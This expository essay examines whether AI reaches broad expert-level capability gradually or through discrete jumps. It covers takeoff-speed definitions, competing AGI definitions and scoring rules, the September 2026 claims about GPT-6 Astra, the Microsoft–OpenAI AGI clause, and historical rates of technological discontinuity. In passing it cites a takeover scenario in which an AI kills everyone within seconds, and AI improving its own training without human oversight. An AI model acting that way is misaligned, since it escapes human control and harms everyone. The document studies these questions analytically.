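# Does AI Progress Reach Broad Expert-Level Capability Gradually or Through Discrete Transitions?

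## What a claim of a discrete transition says

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved enormously since about 2010. Some people who study them think the improvement has been continuous, though sometimes fast, with each system somewhat better than the last. Others think it has come in distinct stages, and that AI has entered or will soon enter a stage in which it does expert-level scientific and economic work across many fields and at large scale. To claim a transition is to claim that AI has passed from one stage to a qualitatively different one. People who claim this often do not state exactly what changed.

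Most of the systems in question are large language models, which developers train in two main steps. In pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the predictions better. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks. A person, another model, or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

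The inputs to AI progress have grown fairly smoothly. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the computing power ("compute") used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Prediction error also falls smoothly, following a power law in which each doubling of an input cuts the error by about the same fraction. This pattern has held over six orders of magnitude, but low prediction error is not the same as expert-level work.

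To get closer to that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. The best scores on it rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted most of the text of that report, which was published by the research organization RAND, under human direction. Because a percentage cannot exceed 100, every benchmark curve eventually flattens, even if the models keep improving.

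### Three things that can change

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own metrics, it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The company defines this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that, as of mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

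Even if all of that is true, it doesn't follow that the system was better than the previous trend predicted, that progress has sped up, or that science outside OpenAI looks any different. These are three separate claims, and the word "transition" covers all of them. The first is that there was a jump, a one-off rise in the level of a measure above its past trend. The second is that the pace changed, which means a lasting change in the slope of the trend. The third is that AI's effects on science or the economy changed abruptly.

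An invented series of six yearly scores shows how they differ.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, steady rise | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Score, jump in year 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Score, change of pace from year 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| AI's share of the work (%), with the steady scores | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 60 |

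After the jump, the score goes back to gaining ten points a year and stays ten points above the old line. After the change of pace, it gains twenty points a year and the gap keeps widening. The two rows are identical in year 4, so that year's score can't show which of the two has happened. Real scores are noisy, so telling them apart can take much longer than a year.

The last row shows how AI's share of the work could jump even with the steady scores in the first row. This could happen if employers have to check everything a model produces, and checking costs more than the model saves until it gets half its answers right. AI then does little of the work for four years and takes over 40 percent of it in year 5, although the score rose by the same ten points as in every other year. Conversely, if the scores jumped but a regulator approved only a few new uses each year, AI's share of the work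 might rise steadily, from 1 percent to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

The researcher Tom Davidson, in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), distinguishes capabilities takeoff, meaning how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, from impact takeoff, meaning how quickly its effects on the world grow. He thinks a fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but that either can be faster than the other. Regulation or safety concerns might delay the use of advanced AI and ease only over decades. Physical inputs could also limit its impact. In his growth model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stay fixed. But people might also adopt more advanced systems faster, so that effects that had lagged behind capabilities catch up quickly.

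Sarma and colleagues divide the same process into three stages. In the first, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, products and workflows incorporate it. In the third, productivity, labor markets or security measurably change. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right.

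Some proposed tests for a break combine its different senses. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) offers five signs for distinguishing a rupture from ordinary technological progress. Three of them are whether simple scaling models still predict performance, whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labor markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Each is worth watching, but the first mostly detects jumps, the second bears on pace and the third on effects, so mixed results would not be contradictory and a single verdict would hide most of the information.

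### Gradual does not mean slow

Much of the argument about transitions used the labels "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff", which have caused trouble because writers define them differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them by duration. As AI Impacts, a research group, summarizes his definitions, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined them by economic growth. He considers takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

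World output now takes around twenty years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which no one alive has seen worldwide, and Christiano's "slow" scenario then reaches 100 percent a year. That scenario could easily count as moderate on Bostrom's timescale. Christiano's definition rules out a leap directly from the ordinary world to the transformed one.

A smooth rise in AI output can still look sudden from outside. The online post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years and remain too small to notice until it is about to dominate. Christiano replied with an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, AI output might run 1/81,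 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3. Total output is then about 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4, so its yearly growth rises from roughly 2 percent to 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent, even though AI output grows at the same rate throughout.

This case is at the edge of Christiano's definition, since output about doubles in the four years before it doubles in one, and any growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling. With faster AI growth, output does not double over four years before it doubles in one. If AI output rises tenfold a year, the same calculation gives a first one-year doubling that begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, after four years in which the whole economy grew by about 12 percent. AI output grows smoothly in both cases.

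Christiano had once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at 30 percent. In that reply he raised it to 40 or 50 percent, nearly all of it in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which would spread the growth over more years. Another participant thought this effect was small enough to ignore. Whether smooth progress comes with economic warning therefore depends heavily on the size of this effect.

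Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime theorist of AI risk, rejects economic growth as a measure of how abrupt the transition is. In the future he considers most likely, growth stays near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so output statistics would never show the transition.

Gradual progress may even reach expert-level capability sooner. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that on a smooth path, AI of middling ability is already helping to build better AI, whereas a sharp break late in the process suggests that AI contributed little to AI development until near the end. Davidson likewise states that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means human-level AI arrives later.

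The clearest definition of continuity measures progress against inputs rather than time. Shah and colleagues assume only that general capability will not make large discontinuous jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort grow relatively gradually, and they expressly set no limit on how fast capability can grow in calendar time. For example, if a company releases nothing for two years and then trains a model on sixteen times the compute, a chart of capability by date will show a jump, but the model may fall exactly on the trend line in a chart of capability by compute.

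### The positions people hold

Sarma and colleagues describe three views that recur in the debate. On the gradual view, which they associate with Christiano, AI will first accelerate AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. On this view, people outside the laboratories will see effects at each step, and AI will take years to go from human-level to substantially superhuman.

On the rapid view, once AI systems can do a large part of AI research, they improve their successors, which do the research better still, and years of progress fit into months or weeks. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, could run inside a company before it has much effect on the wider economy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a position near this view in *An Alien Mind*. He reports a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue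 into recursive self-improvement, and he thinks the systems of the next few years are likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". Such jumps could occur without a rise above trend, because steady but steep progress also produces a large gain from one generation to the next.

The third view is that bottlenecks persist. Algorithmic research may yield less and less for the same effort, or progress may be limited by hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. It could then take a decade or more to get from AI that fully automates research and development to AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. Critics answer that this view underestimates how well very capable systems could work around bottlenecks.

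These views do not divide neatly into "gradual" and "sudden". The rapid view requires a change of pace but not a jump. The gradual view allows even a drastic change of pace, provided that weaker versions of it come first. Only the bottleneck view predicts that acceleration will be limited or short-lived, and it does not rule out a jump on the way to human level. A separate bottleneck argument concerns effects. It holds that capability may advance rapidly while regulation, reorganization and construction keep the economy moving at its old pace. This argument is compatible with all three views.

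### Why the difference matters

The obvious thing at stake is how much warning there would be before AI becomes dangerous. According to Davidson, a faster takeoff, other things being equal, leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, less time for AI progress to spread beyond a few leading actors, and less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are too weak to be dangerous themselves.

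The lessons of research on current models may not carry over to later ones. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, and it initially withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is weak by today's standards, as a kind of rehearsal for that moment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company now views the first human-level system as one point in a series. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models helps. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to its models, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. The same document says that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Scores can rise smoothly even when developers change how they train the models, and behavior may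 change less smoothly than the scores.

How much warning people get depends mainly on how fast AI progresses in calendar time, while whether safety methods carry over from one system to the next depends mainly on the size of the step between them, so one is possible without the other. Shah and colleagues plan for progress that is continuous and possibly very fast. Continuity lets them test safety methods on each generation and prepare only for capabilities plausible within the next several increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI. But if AI accelerates its own development, there may be very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, so they expect to hand some of the safety work to AI in that case.

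### The order in which to judge a claim

A claim of a discrete transition first requires a threshold, which is the level of capability or effect that counts as having entered the new stage. Without one, no evidence could count against the claim. It then requires a prior, based on the history of other technologies and on arguments about AI in particular, because a rare kind of event requires stronger evidence than a common one. Progress must then be measured on more than a single test, where a sudden gain may be an artifact of the test, and comparing models released years apart requires a common scale. With such a scale, researchers can test for a break in the trend and ask whether it is a jump or a change in the rate of progress.

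Test scores don't show whether AI does the work of experts outside the test, so the record of real scientific and economic work has to be checked separately, for both breadth and scale. The feedback from AI into AI research should be checked last, since it is mostly relevant to what will happen next. It is also the hardest step for an outsider because, as Sarma and colleagues note, AI companies own the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes.

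## How to define broad expert-level capability

Most proposed thresholds for general AI capability are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud and Shane Legg. Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. People have since applied it to everything from the chatbots of 2023 to machines that could run civilization without humans.

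Broad expert-level capability, meaning performance at the level of skilled professionals across most cognitive fields, lies somewhere in that range. Nobody can check whether an AI system has reached it without first deciding what "skilled", "most" and "cognitive" mean, and settling a few points the phrase omits.

### Choices in setting the threshold

"Most" is the loosest of these words. It covers both a system that matches professionals in 51 percent of fields and one that matches them in 95 percent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel complain that Google DeepMind's levels of AGI treat every system as either narrow or general, a criticism recounted in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They propose five levels of generality instead. A system at the fourth level operates successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains,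 while one at the fifth can do every cognitive task that people do. AI could reach the fourth level years before the fifth.

The strictest definition is probably that of "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that this milestone isn't useful to forecast because it comes after the events people should be preparing for.

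Expert-level capability has to be measured against people who have the skill in question, because a comparison with the general population can set the bar too low. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to test AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten would be remarkable, but it might not be an expert at anything. If one adult in 200 is a doctor, a system can beat 99 percent of adults at diagnosis and still be worse than every doctor.

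Even then, the standard rises as experts get better tools, which now include AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. They therefore compare their most advanced systems with human experts who have only the technology of 2010.

An AI system can do well at the tasks that make up a job but badly at the job as a whole. Suppose a project has ten steps, a failure at any step ruins it, and the system gets each step right 95 percent of the time. It will finish about 60 percent of such projects (0.95 to the tenth power). With thirty steps, it will finish about 21 percent. This calculation underestimates the completion rate, since people and AI systems both catch some of their own mistakes.

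A definition can require either that AI can do the work or that it actually does it. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that a demonstration should be enough, because law, ethics and social acceptance can all delay the use of a system that works. That is the right choice for separating changes in capability from changes in their effects, but it leaves out cost. A system that matches a tax adviser at ten times the adviser's fee is expert-level, but it won't do much of the world's tax work.

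It also matters whether a test covers the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and surrounding software. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, since that is what people use and companies often don't disclose the parts. They acknowledge that a model then gets "smarter" whenever someone improves the software around it. The effect can be large. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 63 percent on one puzzle benchmark with the testers' own software around it and over 98 percent with OpenAI's. Comparing last year's model in plain software with this year's in the best available software will therefore show a jump that is partly due to the software.

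Most definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), however, makes embodiment one of its ten axes. Including physical work would turn the threshold largely into a test of robotics. But excluding it is difficult because a lot of expert work is both physical and cognitive. An AI chemist, for example, needs a laboratory robot or a human assistant to run experiments, and whoever applies the definition has to decide whether using the assistant counts as help.

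### What would pass under the main definitions

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). Their scheme has five levels above ordinary software.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
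| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The level names are a little misleading, because the threshold for "Competent AGI" is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which is the ordinary professional standard. "Competent AGI" is therefore already broad expert-level capability if an expert is a typical professional. If an expert is someone noticeably better than most colleagues, the corresponding level is "Expert AGI".

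The scheme's main weakness is that nobody has built the tests it needs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that grades definitions by how well someone could use them to settle a claim, rates the scheme highly for making generality and autonomy explicit. But it finds that the percentiles need to be specified further, that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or benchmarks, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. That laboratory also builds AI systems, so it would be evaluating its own products.

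Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most "economically valuable work". This is closer to what people care about than a percentile on a test, and it makes autonomy part of the definition. Morris and colleagues place it at their Exceptional level, which seems debatable because an employer would often be glad to have an average worker who was cheap and could work around the clock. In *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026), Benjamin Todd took the charter to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and he thought AI clearly did not yet meet that standard.

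The work that counts as "economically valuable" under the charter's definition changes as machines take it over. Around 1800, most people worked on farms. Machines now outperform people at nearly all the work those farmers did, but we don't consider those machines AGI, because people moved to other work that became more valuable. AI could likewise take over most of the work people did in 2020, while most of the economy's value shifted to work AI still did badly. Some forecasters address this by fixing the list of tasks at a particular year, asking what fraction of the cognitive tasks of 2020 AI has automated.

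*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and uses no economic criteria. Its tests come from the psychology of human intelligence and cover ten abilities, each counting for 10 percent of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

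Hendrycks and colleagues say their test doesn't measure specialized know-how, so a full score wouldn't amount to broad expert-level capability. A well-educated adult can't necessarily design a bridge or draft a merger agreement. In other ways the test is harder than expert work requires, since it includes keeping a musical beat and drawing circles quickly with a mouse. A system could do most of the world's desk jobs and still lose points on both. The score is therefore more useful for identifying missing abilities than as a threshold for professional work.

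Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets the bar much higher. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and uses a computer in all the ways a remote employee would. It has no body, though it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. It runs as millions of copies, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because the definition includes the number of copies, a Nobel-level model that was too expensive to run in bulk wouldn't qualify.

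The group AI Futures sets a similarly demanding threshold but doesn't include the copies. Its "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This threshold is much higher than "Competent AGI", although both describe broad, human-level capability.

Holden Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd likes that this includes a system that is superb at research but hopeless at most other jobs, which could matter more than a competent generalist. He also points out that the definition doesn't indicate which systems would have such an effect. In practice, people could confirm that a system qualified only after the change had begun, and by then the evidence would reflect the economy's response as well as the AI's capability.

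A list of concrete tasks is easier to check. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a list of ten, with eight successes counting as strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are things capable people do, such as following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other three are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. To reach eight, a system has to do at least one of these three, which almost no human ever does. A system could therefore match skilled professionals in every field and still fail the test.

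Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think exact thresholds are unnecessary. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use the Legg–Hutter measure as its scale, which is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. They mark two rough regions on this continuum. AGI means the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually everything. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

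The gap between those two regions is enormous, and broad expert-level capability falls inside it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this but say their purposes don't require a finer distinction. Judging whether a particular transition has happened does require one. A continuous scale also doesn't show that AI moves along it smoothly. Temperature is continuous, but it can drop suddenly in an oven when someone opens the door. The Legg–Hutter measure can't settle whether real systems have jumped, because it is theoretical and nobody can test a system on every computable task. Genewein and colleagues suggest, on other grounds, that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture of the future than a single step at AGI.

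### One profile, three verdicts

After these choices are made, someone still has to combine many scores into one verdict. For example, an invented AI system has these percentiles among working professionals in ten equally important fields: programming 99, mathematics 99, translation 97, tax advice 95, contract law 93, medical diagnosis 91, market research 60, architecture 45, project management 30 and negotiation 10. Its Google DeepMind level under each of three rules is as follows.

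| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fields | 72nd percentile | Competent |
| Weakest field | 10th percentile | Emerging |
| Level reached in most fields | Six of ten at or above the 90th | Expert |

Morris and colleagues use a version of the "most fields" rule. If "most" means more than half, this system would be an Expert AGI, even though it negotiates worse than nine out of ten negotiators. Requiring eight out of ten fields would put it two levels lower with the same scores. It would fail at Expert and also at Competent, because only seven of its scores reach the 50th percentile.

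*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows the same problem with real scores. Fourati objects that an average lets a high score in one ability make up for a total failure in another, and recalculates the GPT-5 profile with formulas that progressively limit this compensation. The formulas are generalized means, which raise each score to a power *p*, average the results, and take the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, until in the limit only the lowest one matters.

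GPT-5 scores 58 percent with the ordinary average (Hendrycks and colleagues report 57), 16 percent with the geometric mean (*p* = 0), and zero with the harmonic mean (*p* = −1). Fourati prefers to average the score over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24 percent.

The 16 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because it mostly reflects how small a number Fourati happened to substitute for a zero score. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so the zero for memory storage would make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by using a tiny positive number instead. If that number were 1 percent, the same formula would give about 39 percent.

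The choice of rule for combining scores can also create a jump. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that its score for memory storage has risen from 0 to 30. The ordinary average rises by only three points, while the geometric mean rises from about 16 to about 54. Both calculations are correct. The larger increase is closer to the truth if poor long-term memory really is holding back everything else, but the formula assumes that it is, and only evidence of how the system works in practice could confirm it.

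It makes sense to use different rules for different kinds of score. Counting how many fields reach the bar is reasonable when the fields are separate, since being bad at architecture doesn't make a system worse at contract law. A minimum is better for an ability like long-term memory, which affects work in nearly every field. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent on their scale with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the full profile with the total. Chojecki's scale combines the two approaches. It measures generality as the share of task families in which a system reaches a set quality, then combines that share with the other nine axes using a weighted geometric mean.

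### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Huxiu, his post also mentioned the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra and the 400,000 Nvidia processors due to come online next. Both companies profit from the claim, which is a reason to look for evidence.

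AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the release, points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Elon Musk had made a more specific, falsifiable prediction a few days earlier. He expected AI to be able to do all purely digital work by the end of 2027.

The AGI Society, a research organization, assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and a test in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society found evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence but no direct evaluation of Astra on others. For the imitation game, it had to use results from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

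It also caught the easy mistake of combining a company's best results from several systems, which can add up to a breadth that none of those systems has. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and this made the AGI claims look stronger. But a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it.

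Whether Brockman's claim is true depends on the definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. By that definition Brockman was right, but AGI had arrived about three years before he said so. The Google DeepMind scale would rate Astra by where it ranks among skilled professionals in most fields. The headline results that the AGI Society lists are mostly percentages of test items solved, which don't give such a rank. Under OpenAI's own charter, Brockman would have needed to show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and his phrase "for me personally" suggests that he wasn't trying to.

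The older AGI researchers didn't agree with each other either. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a Scientific American article, Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Joscha Bach replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. That is an odd objection to a claim of human-level AI, since a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can, but faster, would meet most of the definitions above. He also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark, which is a more serious objection and harder to test.

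For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces how this clause developed. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead set the threshold at systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is precise, but it measures profit rather than general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent.

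OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's decision or through 2030, whichever came first.

Six months later, the two companies switched to fixed dates. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that its license to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Microsoft's announcement never mentions AGI, and Willison infers from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applies. That seems right for the revenue share, but it is less certain for the research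 methods, which the announcement doesn't mention.

The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, and Microsoft says it wanted predictability. Still, with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, they tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally settled on fixed dates. By the time Brockman said "we're there", whether he was right no longer affected the revenue share.

### Whether a vague boundary empties the concept

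Some people argue that if nobody can say where broad expert-level capability begins, the term refers to nothing. This is a version of an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Similarly, no system becomes broadly capable by mastering one more field out of a hundred, so it can seem that no system ever becomes broadly capable.

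The argument proves too much, because it would also imply that adulthood, cities and baldness don't exist, since they lack sharp boundaries too. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a destination can be real without having a sharp edge. A traveler heading for the mountains may not be able to say which step first took them into the mountains, but can be sure of having arrived when there are peaks on every side.

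Irving's reply works only if there is something distinctive about the human level, and people disagree about that. Goertzel calls it "an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher. Todd thinks it matters a great deal. AI that can do only part of what people do is a tool that makes them more productive but leaves them to do the rest. Once AI can do almost all of it, it adds to the supply of workers, and human labor could stop limiting growth and research. Todd's argument seems strong, at least for cognitive work. It also shows why the boundary is gradual, since AI takes over the last few tasks that need a person one at a time.

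A subtler objection is that even if vague concepts are acceptable, this one may no longer be useful. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term worked well enough when AI was far from all of them, she argues, but current AI meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others', so the word leads people to think they are discussing the same thing when they aren't. She recommends naming the particular milestone that matters and explaining why it matters. Irving's point doesn't answer this objection, but the two are compatible, because a vague concept can refer to something real and still be too imprecise for a particular discussion.

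Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that AGI marks no discontinuity in AI systems' properties or in their effects on the world, and that a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act. They also suggest that if AGI were such a momentous milestone, it would be obvious when someone had built it. They look right so far about declarations. But there would also be no obvious moment if AI reached an important level of capability gradually, so the lack of one doesn't show that reaching that level is unimportant.

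A definition with a soft edge still allows the claim that AI entered a new stage at some point between 2024 and 2028. A precise date, such as September 3, 2026, requires either a definition with a sharp line or evidence that something changed abruptly at that time.

One practical way is to set a lower threshold that a system must clearly pass before anyone should say the transition has begun, and an upper threshold after which nobody could reasonably deny that it has happened. The lower one might be the median professional's standard on day-long tasks in half of all desk-based occupations, and the upper one might be the 90th percentile on month-long projects in 95 percent of them. Both would use the list of occupations from a fixed year and the same rules about tools, and both would require the system to work without human help and at no more than the human cost. The numbers are debatable,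 but the time AI takes to get from the lower threshold to the upper one measures how abrupt the transition is.

The familiar definitions already give a rough version of that measurement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared their definition met in 2023, but as of September 2026 no one had shown that any system met the one in OpenAI's charter. Across all the definitions, then, the arrival of general AI has already taken at least three years. Toner notes that if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a child to that of a graduate, it would have met most of the definitions at about the same time. Some of the gap exists because the charter is more demanding, and a sudden advance could still let AI meet many of the remaining definitions at once.

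## What past technologies and the main arguments lead one to expect

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. Priors matter a lot because the evidence from AI is noisy. Suppose a year's test scores are four times as likely with a jump in AI capability as without one. Someone who started at 1 percent should move to about 4 percent, and someone who started at 14 percent should move to about 39 percent. Both starting points have some support in the history of other technologies.

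### How often other technologies have jumped

The fullest count of sudden jumps in past technologies is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts looked for inventions that seemed to have caused sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one, it chose a quantity the invention might have changed, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and extended the earlier trend in that quantity.

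The researchers measured a jump by how many more years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. In their example, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged the old trend clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

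They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of trends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 53% |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39% |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 | 32% |

Ten events produced all the jumps in the last row. The most famous is the invention of nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times TNT's power, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the paper found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

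The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Until then, ships had held the speed record for the crossing. For carrying military payloads across the Atlantic, this was a jump in speed equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But planes had been getting faster since 1903. Their speed didn't count toward this record until one of them could fly some 1,600 miles, so more than a decade of steady improvement showed up at once.

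Many celebrated inventions did not put progress even ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Penicillin caused no jump of that size in US syphilis deaths, which were already falling. Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained one either. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and the ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018.

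AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the shares in the table are not the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. It treats them as a loose upper bound, though it may have missed some jumps because it covered only part of the history of some trends. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten events were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic. An informal tally of 50 technologies, whose compiler tried to pick them more or less at random, found a plausible big jump in 12 of them, or 24 percent. That tally used impressions instead of data, so it is only mild evidence.

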